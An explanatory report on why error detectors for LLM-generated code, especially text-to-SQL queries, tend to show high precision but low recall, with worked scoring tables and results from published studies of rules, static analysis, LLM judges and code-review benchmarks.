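# Why error detectors for generated code have high precision but low recall, and how many errors they miss

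## What is an error detector for generated code, and how is it scored?

An error detector is a program that examines code written by a large language model and flags outputs it judges to be wrong, without access to the right answer. It usually sits between the generator, meaning the model or system that writes the code, and the person who will use the result. Flagged outputs go back for repair or on to a human reviewer, and the rest go through to the user. Many detectors are usually right when they flag an output, but they miss most of the wrong outputs.

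Much of the research on this problem concerns text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Text-to-SQL is well suited to studying error detection because a query is short and its result is easy to compare with the correct one.

### A query that runs and returns the wrong number

Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *SQLENS*, describe a typical failure in a bank's database. A user asks how many clients of the Jesenik branch are women. Two hints come with the question: a column named A2 holds the names of regions, and the database records women as "F". A correct query would look like this:

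```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM client
JOIN district ON client.district_id = district.district_id
WHERE client.gender = 'F' AND district.A2 = 'Jesenik'
```

It matches each client to a district, keeps the women in Jesenik and counts them. The answer is 26.

The generated query returned 0. It filtered for "jesenik" with a small j, which matches nothing in the database, and for the gender "Female" instead of "F". It also went through an unneeded table of accounts, matching client numbers to unrelated account numbers. Correcting only the name and gender changes the answer to 23, which looks plausible, whereas a user might be suspicious of 0.

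The database returned no error because the query was valid SQL. A semantic error is an error in code that runs without an error message but does not do what the user asked. Other mistakes stop the code from running properly. If a query breaks SQL's grammar or names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message instead of running it. In other programming languages, the program fails to compile or crashes.

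Nearly all the mistakes of modern text-to-SQL systems are semantic errors. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong queries of one generator, CodeS, on Spider and BIRD, two common text-to-SQL benchmarks. Semantic errors made up 168 of 170 errors on Spider and 658 of 667 on BIRD. In pilot experiments, *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of wrong queries raised an error when run.

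### Kinds of detector

The simplest detector runs the code and flags it if it crashes or returns an error message. A hand-written rule flags a pattern associated with mistakes. For example, one rule in SQLENS, Gong and colleagues' system, flags any query whose result is empty or has a column of only zeros or missing values. This rule would catch the Jesenik query when it returns 0, but not when it returns 23. Static analysis checks code without running it. It can check whether the columns a query matches are linked in the database's schema, which is enough to expose the false match between client numbers and account numbers. A test suite runs the code on chosen inputs and compares each output with an expected one.

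The remaining kinds rely on machine learning. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question and the generated code and judges whether the code is correct. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (*Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, 2026) use a variation that translates the query back into ordinary language and looks for changes in meaning. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of correct and wrong code to estimate the probability that new code is correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (*Error Detection for Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing*, 2023) trained one on the mistakes of three text-to-SQL systems.

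Designers often combine several kinds of detector. SQLENS collects 14 signals, nine from the database and five from a language model, and a classifier weighs them to make one prediction per query. Hong and colleagues apply fixed rules first, then pass the findings to a language model they trained to recognize twelve types of error.

### How researchers decide which outputs are wrong

Scoring a detector requires the right answer, which the detector itself doesn't use. Benchmarks supply this answer as a gold query, a reference query treated as correct.

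For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), eleven students wrote 10,181 questions, with 5,693 distinct gold queries, for 200 databases. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, which has 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases. BIRD's databases are much larger and messier than Spider's, and its questions can come with hints, as in the Jesenik example, which is from BIRD. Two annotators independently wrote a query for each BIRD question. If the results differed, experts stepped in until everyone agreed. Studies of detectors mostly use the development sets, which contain 1,034 questions for Spider and 1,534 for BIRD.

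The usual way to mark a generated query is to run it and the gold query on the same database. If the results match, the generated query counts as correct. Execution accuracy is the share of questions whose generated query passes this test. *ReToolSQL* (2026) follows BIRD's convention of treating each result as an unordered set of rows, so a query that returns the right rows in the wrong order still passes.

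When BIRD appeared in 2023, GPT-4 reached an execution accuracy of 54.89%, compared with 92.96% for humans. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that by August 2026 the leaderboard had reached 82%, frontier models could score in the mid-80s, and their own model, trained specially for the task, had passed human level. Detectors therefore have fewer wrong queries to find. More than four in ten of GPT-4's queries were wrong in 2023, compared with fewer than two in ten for the best systems in 2026.

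Execution accuracy can count a wrong query as correct or a correct query as wrong. A wrong query may return the right result by luck. For example, a user might ask for people aged 34 or over, and the generated query might select people older than 34. If nobody in the database is exactly 34, the results match. Liu and colleagues class such a query as a semantic error because it would fail on other data, although they label queries mainly by comparing results. No procedure can decide in general whether two SQL queries would return the same results on every possible database, so researchers have to approximate.

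Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, measured how much a single database lets through. They changed one detail at a time in Spider's gold queries, for instance a number or a comparison sign, and checked whether the results changed too. One database failed to separate 5% of the altered queries from the originals. With 1,000 randomly generated databases, the figure fell below 1%. They then kept a small selection of these databases for everyday use. (They call this selection a test suite, but it needs the gold query, so it is a way of marking queries and not a detector.)

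A good query can also fail because it differs harmlessly from the reference query. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, point out that a request for a list of customers could reasonably produce names, ID numbers or both, yet most evaluation software allows only one reference query per question. Some reference queries are also wrong. These mistakes affect every detector's score, because the benchmark's labels determine which flags count as right.

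### The two-by-two table

In an invented example, a generator writes 1,000 queries, and a comparison with the gold queries shows that 300 are wrong. A detector that has not seen the gold queries flags 100 of the 1,000, and 90 of those are wrong.

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 210 | 690 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 210 wrong queries without a flag are the misses. The main scores all come from dividing one number in this table by another:

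| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | wrong outputs ÷ all outputs | 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% |
| Precision | flagged wrong outputs ÷ all flagged outputs | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Recall | flagged wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | 90 ÷ 300 = 30% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs | 10 ÷ 700 = 1.4% |
| Residual error rate | unflagged wrong outputs ÷ all unflagged outputs | 210 ÷ 900 = 23.3% |

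The residual error rate matters most to someone who receives only the unflagged queries. The detector lowers the share of wrong queries they receive only from 30% to 23.3%, even though nine out of ten of its flags are right.

This person could not have seen the problem from precision, which is calculated from only the top row of the table. If that row stays the same, precision is 90% no matter how many of the 900 unflagged queries are wrong. If 10 of them are wrong, recall is 90% and the residual error rate is about 1%. If 810 are wrong, recall drops to 10% and the residual error rate rises to 90%.

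A precision of 100% means little without the number of flags. Suppose a detector flags only one of the 1,000 queries, and that query is wrong. Precision is 100%, but recall is 1 in 300, and 299 of the 999 unflagged queries are wrong, which is almost exactly the error rate with no detector.

Precision also depends on how often the generator makes mistakes. Suppose a better generator gets only 50 of 1,000 queries wrong, while the detector keeps its recall of 30% and its false-alarm rate of 1.4%. The detector would then flag about 15 wrong queries and 14 correct ones. Its precision would fall from 90% to roughly 50% because there are fewer wrong queries to find, even though it can still tell wrong queries from correct ones as well as before.

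Some studies condense the table into one number. Accuracy is the share of all outputs that the detector classifies correctly, here 780 of 1,000, or 78%. A detector that flags nothing would still score 70%. The F1 score, here 45%, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two.

Many detectors, including the classifier of Chen and colleagues, estimate the probability that a query is correct. The designer chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every query whose probability falls below it. Raising the threshold flags more queries, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls. Precision and recall figures therefore describe a detector at one threshold. To compare detectors across all thresholds, Chen and colleagues also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly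 chosen correct query gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

### Other names for the same scores

Some researchers call the detector a verifier, which rejects the outputs it flags and accepts the rest. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, or 1 minus recall, which is 70% in the example. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects, which is the same as the false-alarm rate. The false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the residual error rate because the numerator of both is the 210 misses. The denominator is the 300 wrong queries for the false acceptance rate and the 900 unflagged queries for the residual error rate.

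The term "false positive" has a less consistent meaning. Hong and colleagues use it for a correct query that the detector flags. Zhong and colleagues, writing about ways to grade queries, use it for nearly the opposite, a wrong query that passes.

The same ambiguity affects precision and recall. Gong and colleagues treat wrong queries as the positive class, the one the detector is trying to find, and so do Hong and colleagues. Liu and colleagues report both versions, with "positive" precision and recall for correct queries and "negative" precision and recall for wrong ones. In the invented example, taking correct queries as positive gives a precision of 690 ÷ 900, or 76.7%, and a recall of 690 ÷ 700, or 98.6%, even though the detector misses 70% of all errors. This precision is 100% minus the residual error rate, and this recall is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.

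Chen and colleagues' tables have the same two sets of columns, and the scores in them can differ widely. One of their baselines flags queries to which the generator, SmBoP, assigned a low probability. Its recall is 94.5% in the "positive" columns and 18.9% in the "negative" ones, and only the second figure is the share of errors it finds.

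## How common is high precision with low recall?

Detectors that run a query or check it against fixed rules normally have high precision and very low recall. Detectors that use language models vary much more. Some show the same pattern, while others are weak on both scores or fairly good on both. A few find most errors but also reject a large share of correct code.

### Six detectors on the same queries

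Hong and colleagues compared six detectors on the queries that GPT-4o wrote for BIRD's 1,534 development questions. GPT-4o's execution accuracy was 55.87%, so 857 queries were correct and 677 were wrong. The counts in the last two columns follow from these totals and the published scores.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Wrong queries flagged (of 677) | Correct queries flagged (of 857) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
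| Execution failure | 100% | 2.95% | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 100% | 6.50% | 44 | 0 |
| Self-detection | 47.70% | 29.10% | 197 | 216 |
| Self-correction | 61.93% | 30.28% | 205 | 126 |
| SQLFixAgent | 76.73% | 70.61% | 478 | 145 |
| ErrorLLM | 80.12% | 76.22% | 516 | 128 |

The execution check cannot produce a false alarm here, because a query that returns no result cannot match the gold query's result, but it caught only 20 of the 677 wrong queries. The fixed rules, which also compare the query's structure with the question and the database schema, caught 44, again without a false alarm.

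Self-detection prompts GPT-4o to assess its own query, and self-correction prompts it to find and fix mistakes in one step. Both missed about 70% of the errors, and neither was very precise. Self-detection flagged more correct queries than wrong ones. It classified 54.63% of all queries correctly, while a detector that flagged nothing would score 55.87%.

SQLFixAgent, which repairs queries, and ErrorLLM, Hong and colleagues' own system, are clear exceptions, each with precision and recall above 70%. ErrorLLM's output includes every flag from the fixed rules, so its trained language model accounts for about 472 of the 516 errors found and all 128 false alarms. Hong and colleagues ran the rival detectors themselves and trained ErrorLLM's model on examples from BIRD's training set, so its lead could be smaller on unfamiliar databases.

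### Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging its own queries

Gong and colleagues tested how well a model can assess its own work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote queries for BIRD using a plain prompt and three published text-to-SQL systems, DIN-SQL, MAC-SQL and CHESS. The same model then judged the queries in two ways. In one test, it answered yes or no when asked if the query was correct. In the other, it rated its confidence from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or lower counted as flagging the query.

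| System that produced the queries | Prevalence | Yes/no: precision | Yes/no: recall | Confidence: precision | Confidence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 40.9% | 57.70% | 10.02% | 64.22% | 2.72% |
| DIN-SQL | 60.5% | 86.83% | 42.99% | 92.27% | 17.84% |
| MAC-SQL | 40.0% | 65.51% | 7.83% | 72.69% | 5.16% |
| CHESS | 32.1% | 50.89% | 15.71% | 61.87% | 4.90% |

Recall was below 20% in seven of the eight tests. In the worst case, the model flagged fewer than 3% of the wrong queries. Precision was high only for DIN-SQL. For the other three systems it ranged from 51% to 73%, so most of these results combine very low recall with moderate precision.

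SQLENS, Gong and colleagues' own detector, was more balanced, with recall of 45% to 76% and precision of 53% to 82% across the four systems.

### Precision compared with prevalence

A detector that flagged queries at random would have a precision equal to the prevalence of errors, which is the baseline for the scores above. About 60% of DIN-SQL's queries were wrong, so a precision of 87% or 92% is less impressive than it seems. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the prevalence was 44.1%, so self-detection, with a precision of 47.70%, did barely better than chance.

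The relationship is easiest to see with odds, meaning the number of wrong queries for each correct one:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [recall ÷ false-alarm rate]

The left side is the odds that a flagged query is wrong. The first bracket on the right is the odds before any checking, and the second is the factor by which a flag multiplies them. If the factor is 5, the detector is five times as likely to flag a wrong query as a correct one. A detector that flags at random has a factor of 1.

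The factor for DIN-SQL's queries was 7.8 with the confidence method and 4.3 with the yes/no question. ErrorLLM's factor was 5.1, so its flags were more informative than the yes/no flags on DIN-SQL, even though its precision was lower (80% against 87%). The factor was 2.2 for the yes/no question on CHESS's queries and only 1.2 for self-detection.

Precision falls as generators improve, as in the earlier invented example. The leading system on BIRD in August 2026 got 18% of queries wrong. At that error rate, the confidence method's precision would be 63% instead of 92% if it kept its factor of 7.8, and it could be lower still if the remaining errors are harder to spot.

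### When precision depends on a few dozen flags

The recall figures in Gong and colleagues' study are more reliable than the precision figures, because each set of queries contained several hundred errors but sometimes received very few flags. On the plain prompt's queries, the confidence method raised about 25 flags, and about 16 of them were correct.

Gong and colleagues averaged their scores over five separate parts of the data. Each part had about five flags, so a single flag could change that part's precision by 20 percentage points. The reported spread was 23 points for precision and 1.9 points for recall. A standard 95% confidence interval for 16 correct flags out of 25 runs from about 45% to 80%, which only just rules out random flagging, since the prevalence was 40.9%. The evidence is somewhat stronger for MAC-SQL, where about 43 flags give an interval of roughly 57% to 83%, well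 above the prevalence of 40.0%.

The same caution applies to perfect scores. The fixed rules in Hong and colleagues' study were right 44 times out of 44, but rules with a true precision of 93% would still have a 4% chance of getting all 44 right. The low recall of these detectors is much less doubtful.

### Judges that reject correct code

An LLM judge can catch more than half of the errors. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested Claude Opus on answers about solar-cell research that a system had worked out with SQL queries. Claude Opus accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers, so its recall was 53.4%. It judged 66.4% of all the answers correct, but only 52.6% were. These numbers imply a precision of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 16%. When the judge could also see the queries and their results, its recall rose to 74.0%.

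Other judges reject too much correct code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested three models on more than 700 correct solutions to Python programming tasks, using a plain yes/no question about whether each solution met its written requirement. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected between 20% and 48% of the solutions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The study included no buggy code, so it didn't measure recall.

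How often a model rejects correct code can vary greatly between settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 22.0% of the correct solutions on the HumanEval benchmark and 43.1% on the MBPP benchmark. But when Gong and colleagues asked the same model about its own MAC-SQL queries, it flagged only about 3% of the correct ones.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) then paired each correct solution with a buggy version, so both precision and recall can be calculated. The table shows results for the plain yes/no question on MBPP, with buggy code as the positive class. The precision figures assume equal numbers of correct and buggy solutions.

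| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 35.9% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 34.7% | 72% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 93.4% | 58.5% | 61% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 94.8% | 60.9% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 74.7% | 56% |

This is the reverse of the pattern in text-to-SQL. Recall is around 90% or higher, while precision is not far above the 50% that random flagging would achieve. If a generator got only 18% of its outputs wrong, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 26%, so roughly three in four flags would be false alarms.

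Asking a judge for more detail often made it stricter. When GPT-4o had to explain its verdict, it accepted none of the buggy MBPP solutions, but its false-alarm rate doubled to 74.1%. When it also had to propose a fix, the rate reached 87.9%. Mistral Small's false-alarm rate instead fell from 60.9% to 47.8% when it had to explain its verdict.

Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the reason was a broad claim that the logic was faulty, often without an input on which the code would fail. In another 14.1%, it was a requirement that was not in the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

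The high recall in this study probably overstates how well the judges find bugs. Researchers had planted many of the bugs in short functions, whereas the queries in Gong and colleagues' study contained mistakes that the model had made itself. False-alarm rates also vary between studies. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval solutions in Jin and Chen's 2025 study and 26.2% in their 2026 study, although both used a plain yes/no question.

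### Public benchmarks of code review

Benchmarks for automated code review test detectors on larger pieces of software. A review tool examines a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a codebase, and writes comments on it. Precision is the share of comments that are right, and recall is the share of known defects that the comments identify. The benchmarks below use the histories of real software projects. People probably wrote most of that code, so the results may not fully apply to generated code.

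*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall for seven models. Its benchmark contains 2,269 review tasks from pull requests that went through several rounds of comments and revisions.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.1% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62.5% | 45.5% |
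| GLM-4.7 | 59.6% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.0% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3 Max | 45.9% | 34.1% |

Six of the seven models had higher precision than recall, but the gap was never more than 17 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had fairly similar precision and recall, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Max scored low on both. The known defects in this benchmark are those that human reviewers raised, and about two-thirds concern matters such as naming, layout and missing tests. If a model reported a genuine bug that the reviewers had overlooked, it would count as a false positive, so the true precision may be higher.

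*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found results closer to the familiar pattern of high precision and low recall. The study tested nine review systems on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, found 8.1% of the defects, and 78.0% of its comments were useful. When GPT-5.2 could criticize and revise its own review, it found 33.0% of the defects, and 89.8% of its comments were useful. GPT-5-mini, with the same procedure, found 33.7%, and 72.6% of its comments were useful.

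Usefulness is a looser standard than precision, because a sound suggestion about style counts as useful even if it is unrelated to any defect. The usefulness ratings also depended heavily on which model gave them. Three LLM judges scored the same comments, and the share of GPT-5-mini's comments they rated useful ranged from 41.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 97.5% for GPT-5.4. The judges agreed much more closely on the share of defects each system found, which for Gemini Code Assist ranged only from 7.5% to 8.6%. Pereira and colleagues therefore provide good evidence of low recall but weaker evidence of high precision.

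Newer models find many more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. It counted a bug as found if it appeared among the model's first five comments. Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5, released about five months later, found 71.9%. Scores fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project.

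Yang and colleagues do not report precision, so we cannot tell whether the extra recall came with more false alarms. Claude Opus 5 wrote far more comments than Opus 4.6, about 6.3 per review compared with 2.3. If each review were limited to one comment, the gap in recall would be much smaller, at 42% against 36%. At least one in eight of Opus 5's comments matched the recorded bug, compared with at least one in five for Opus 4.6. The other comments could be false alarms or real bugs that nobody had recorded.

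## Why do execution checks, rules and tests let wrong code through?

Each of these checks covers only one kind of fault. Code that crashes, calls a function that doesn't exist or fails a test is very likely to be wrong. Code without these faults can still do something other than what the user asked, and most of these checks don't compare the code with the request.

### One-sided checks

A one-sided check tests for a property that every correct output must have, such as being able to run. It raises no false alarms, but it misses every wrong output that has the property, so its recall is the share of wrong outputs that lack it.

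A check's precision therefore depends on whether correct code must have the property it tests for. Its recall depends on which mistakes the generator makes, so the same check can have a different recall when the generator changes.

### Wrong queries that run

Only 3% of wrong queries raised an error in Hong and colleagues' pilot experiments, but this share varies between text-to-SQL systems, even when they use the same language model. The table shows how many wrong queries failed to run when Gong and colleagues tested four systems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BIRD.

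| System | Wrong queries | Failed to run | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 684 | 95 | 13.9% |
| DIN-SQL | 989 | 154 | 15.6% |
| MAC-SQL | 631 | 30 | 4.8% |
| CHESS | 497 | 7 | 1.4% |

The difference is probably because some systems already run their own queries, so a second execution check has few failures left to find. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each system repairs its queries. MAC-SQL runs the query and requests a new one if the database returns an error, an empty result or missing values. CHESS runs the query and shows the model the result. DIN-SQL only asks the model to review the query.

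Some databases also run faulty queries without an error message when they could reject them. Shen and colleagues give several examples from SQLite, the database software they used for both BIRD and Spider. If a query puts a non-existent column name in quotation marks, SQLite can treat the name as ordinary text. If a query compares one value with a list using "=", SQLite uses only the first item in the list. SQLite also drops the fraction when it divides two whole numbers, so one query returned 1 instead of 1.416. Another query looked for the highest speed in a column stored as text and ranked 91.610 above 257.320 because 9 comes after 2.

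A rule can catch such mistakes without the user's question, but most mistakes are of other kinds. Shen and colleagues spent about 840 hours classifying 4,602 wrong queries by hand. On BIRD, 26.0% of the errors were recognizable without the question and 36.1% only with it. Most of the rest were in queries too far from correct for the researchers to trace to particular mistakes.

For instance, one question asked whose post was the most popular, but the generated query returned the highest number of views instead of a name. The query is valid and its result looks reasonable, so a rule that doesn't take the question into account cannot detect the error.

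### Four rules from SQLENS

Gong and colleagues scored each signal in SQLENS separately, using only queries that ran. The table shows four of the signals that come from the database. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on BIRD.

| Rule | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL | CHESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal Result | 99.7% / 37.0% | 100% / 6.7% | 98.5% / 13.3% |
| Empty Predicate | 96.1% / 46.8% | 75.8% / 7.8% | 81.3% / 10.6% |
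| Incorrect Join Predicate | 100% / 0.1% | 92.9% / 2.2% | 100% / 0.4% |
| Suboptimal Join Tree | 73.9% / 15.6% | 62.2% / 10.2% | 55.1% / 8.8% |

The Abnormal Result rule flags empty results and columns of only zeros or missing values. It raised 310 flags on DIN-SQL's queries, 309 of them correct, but only 40 on MAC-SQL's, all correct. MAC-SQL already requests a new query when a result is empty or has missing values, so it had probably removed many of the errors this rule can find.

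Empty Predicate runs each condition in a query separately and flags the query if any of them matches nothing. In the Jesenik example, it would flag the search for "jesenik" with a small j. This rule raises more false alarms because a condition that matches nothing is sometimes intentional. About 15 of its 62 flags on MAC-SQL's queries were wrong.

The Incorrect Join Predicate rule flags queries that join two tables on columns the database's schema doesn't link. Its flags are nearly always right, but this mistake is rare. The rule found 13 wrong queries from MAC-SQL, one from DIN-SQL and two from CHESS, so its perfect precision on DIN-SQL and CHESS is based on only three flags.

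The Suboptimal Join Tree rule flags queries that use more tables than they need. An extra table often leaves the result unchanged, so correct queries can break it too. The rule's precision was 45.9% on queries generated with the plain prompt, barely above the 40.9% that random flagging would achieve.

### When an empty result is correct

On Spider, the near-perfect precision of Abnormal Result dropped to 60.0% for the plain prompt, 73.6% for DIN-SQL and 58.8% for MAC-SQL.

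Shen and colleagues found a larger difference with a rule that flags only empty results. On BIRD, it flagged 232 queries across four sets, and all of them were wrong. Only 51 of the 139 queries it flagged across six Spider sets were wrong, a precision of 37%.

The false alarms probably occur because some Spider questions have an empty answer, so even a correct query returns nothing. All six sets had between 13 and 16 false alarms, which would make sense if the same questions caused them each time. On BIRD, no correct query in the four sets returned an empty result.

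The rule's precision therefore depends on what people ask. A company that checks for overdue invoices may often get an empty list because none are overdue. For such a company, the BIRD figures would overstate the rule's precision.

### When the generator improves

Rules can lose recall when a generator improves, because the mistakes that disappear may be the ones the rules can find. Shen and colleagues applied the same rules to queries that MAC-SQL generated with GPT-3.5 and with the stronger GPT-4o, before MAC-SQL's own repair step.

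| Benchmark | Model | Wrong queries | Flagged | Missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | GPT-3.5 | 690 | 361 | 329 | 52.3% | 93.0% |
| BIRD | GPT-4o | 502 | 157 | 345 | 31.3% | 86.3% |
| Spider | GPT-3.5 | 238 | 45 | 193 | 18.9% | 61.6% |
| Spider | GPT-4o | 182 | 15 | 167 | 8.2% | 40.5% |

On BIRD, GPT-4o produced 188 fewer wrong queries than GPT-3.5, but the rules missed 16 more. Almost all the improvement was in queries that the rules would have flagged anyway. More of the unflagged queries are correct, so users still benefit, but the rules catch fewer errors.

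The researchers' manual classification supports this explanation. GPT-4o made 82% fewer errors in SQL grammar or in table and column names than GPT-3.5 (17, down from 96), but only 43% fewer errors overall.

A rule against using "=" with a list of values, however, would have become more useful, because that mistake rose from 15 cases to 22. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of 2026 may make yet another mix of mistakes.

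### Static analysis of calls to libraries

Language models sometimes invent features of software libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. A static tool can compare each call with the library's definitions before the code runs. A mismatch should be good evidence of an error, because a call to a function that does not exist will fail, but a match does not show that the code is correct.

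In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Python code from Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three small open models. The tasks came from DS-1000, Odex and BigCodeBench, benchmarks that require libraries. They used two existing tools, Mypy and Pyright, which check whether values have suitable types. They also built a grammar, a set of formal rules for valid library calls, from the libraries' documentation.

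According to the study, static tools can detect 16% to 70% of all errors, although Pyright's recall reached 82% in one test. The next table shows Pyright's results for two of the generators.

| Benchmark | Generator | Outputs that failed to run | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Claude 3 | 26.9% | 61% | 70% |
| DS-1000 | GPT-4 | 23.2% | 50% | 62% |
| Odex | Claude 3 | 33.1% | 76% | 22% |
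| Odex | GPT-4 | 43.0% | 43% | 82% |
| BigCodeBench | Claude 3 | 21.0% | 32% | 20% |
| BigCodeBench | GPT-4 | 20.4% | 34% | 20% |

In these results, an "error" seems to mean code that failed when run. If it also included code that ran but gave wrong answers, Pyright would have had to flag more than 100% of GPT-4's Odex outputs to get these scores. Recall over all wrong outputs would probably be lower. On DS-1000, 73.1% of Claude 3's outputs ran but 42.7% passed the tests, so about 30% ran but failed.

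On GPT-4's Odex code, Pyright's recall was far above its precision, the reverse of the usual pattern. Miranda-Pena and colleagues point out that many Odex functions return nothing, which is easy for a type checker to flag. But Pyright's precision of 43% was the same as the share of outputs that failed to run, so it must have flagged about 82% of all outputs, and its flags were no better than chance. The same was true of GPT-3.5's Odex code, while on Claude 3's code Pyright had high precision and low recall. Pyright was much more informative on DS-1000, where its precision was more than twice the error rate.

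### How many invented features could static tools find?

The grammar found only 6% to 20% of the outputs with invented library features. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report 100% precision on these features, but they seem to have calculated it only on outputs that contained one, where any flag counts as correct. Across all outputs, only 19% to 61% of the grammar's flags were on code with an error of any kind.

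Gaps in documentation cause both misses and false alarms. The grammar rejected `tf.int32`, a valid data type in TensorFlow, because the documentation it used did not list it. It missed an invented option for `CountVectorizer`, a text-processing tool, because the code imported the tool directly, so the call did not include the library's name. Mypy and Pyright missed a call that passed a list of pairs to a function that accepts only a one-dimensional list, because the type definitions did not specify the number of dimensions.

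To estimate how much better static tools could become, the researchers examined 600 outputs with invented features, 200 from each benchmark. They recorded whether Mypy or Pyright had flagged each output, whether the tool's reason was right, and whether a better static tool could plausibly have caught the problem.

| Benchmark | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of a static tool |
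|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column gives the study's ceiling of 48.5% to 77%, which applies only to invented library features. The ceiling depends on human judgement, although two annotators who labelled a third of the cases mostly agreed. Current tools are well below the ceiling, and many of their correct flags were partly luck. On Odex, the tools flagged 19% of the outputs but gave the right reason for only 4%.

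Much of the possible improvement would come from tracking how data changes as a program runs. For example, averaging one column of a table produces a different type of object from averaging two, and a tool that doesn't record this difference will miss later mistakes.

Other failures depend on information that is not in the code. A static tool can detect that a variable holds a table, but not whether a filter will leave the table empty on the real data. Requests can also be ambiguous: some BigCodeBench tasks mention a "dataset" without specifying its format, so the model writes code for one format and the test supplies another. Ambiguous requests accounted for 36.9% of the sampled cases on Odex and 34.1% on BigCodeBench, but only 1.1% on DS-1000. In another 3% to 7% of cases, the error was in the benchmark's test code. The generator was not clearly at fault in these cases, so the ceiling for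 its genuine mistakes may be higher.

### Static bug detectors for code written by people

Static bug detectors also missed most bugs in code written by people. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) cites an earlier study in which three detectors together located only 4.5% of known bugs. In the paper's own test, SpotBugs, one of the three, located about 12% of single-statement bugs in Java code, but only at its most sensitive setting, which produced more than 200 million warnings. Any warning on the buggy line counted as a success, so the true recall was lower.

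*A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) found similar results a few years later. Error Prone detected 7.5% of bugs and SpotBugs 6%, though two other tools did somewhat better. Of 30 missed bugs examined in the study, 19 required knowledge of a specific field to detect. For instance, one program arranged the columns of a matrix in the wrong order, which a general rule cannot catch without information about the intended order.

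These tools can also have low precision. *An Empirical Study on Bug Severity Estimation using Source Code Metrics* (2022) tested whether warnings pointed to the parts of Java programs that contained known bugs. On the Defects4J collection, SpotBugs had a precision of 7.1% and a recall of 7.2%, while Infer had a precision of 9% and a recall of 1.9%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been unrecorded bugs. Many of the tools' rules also flag patterns that often accompany bugs but can appear in correct code, so a warning from one of them is only weak evidence of an error.

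### Tests that pass wrong code

Tests can detect mistakes that a crash check would miss, but they cover only the inputs that their author chose.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines wrong code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects. Each task describes a problem, such as a bug, and the generator writes a patch, a set of code changes, to fix it. The benchmark accepts a patch if it passes the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the same problem.

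The researchers ran all the developers' other tests on the accepted patches from three systems, CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands. On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed because they had broken something that the benchmark did not test.

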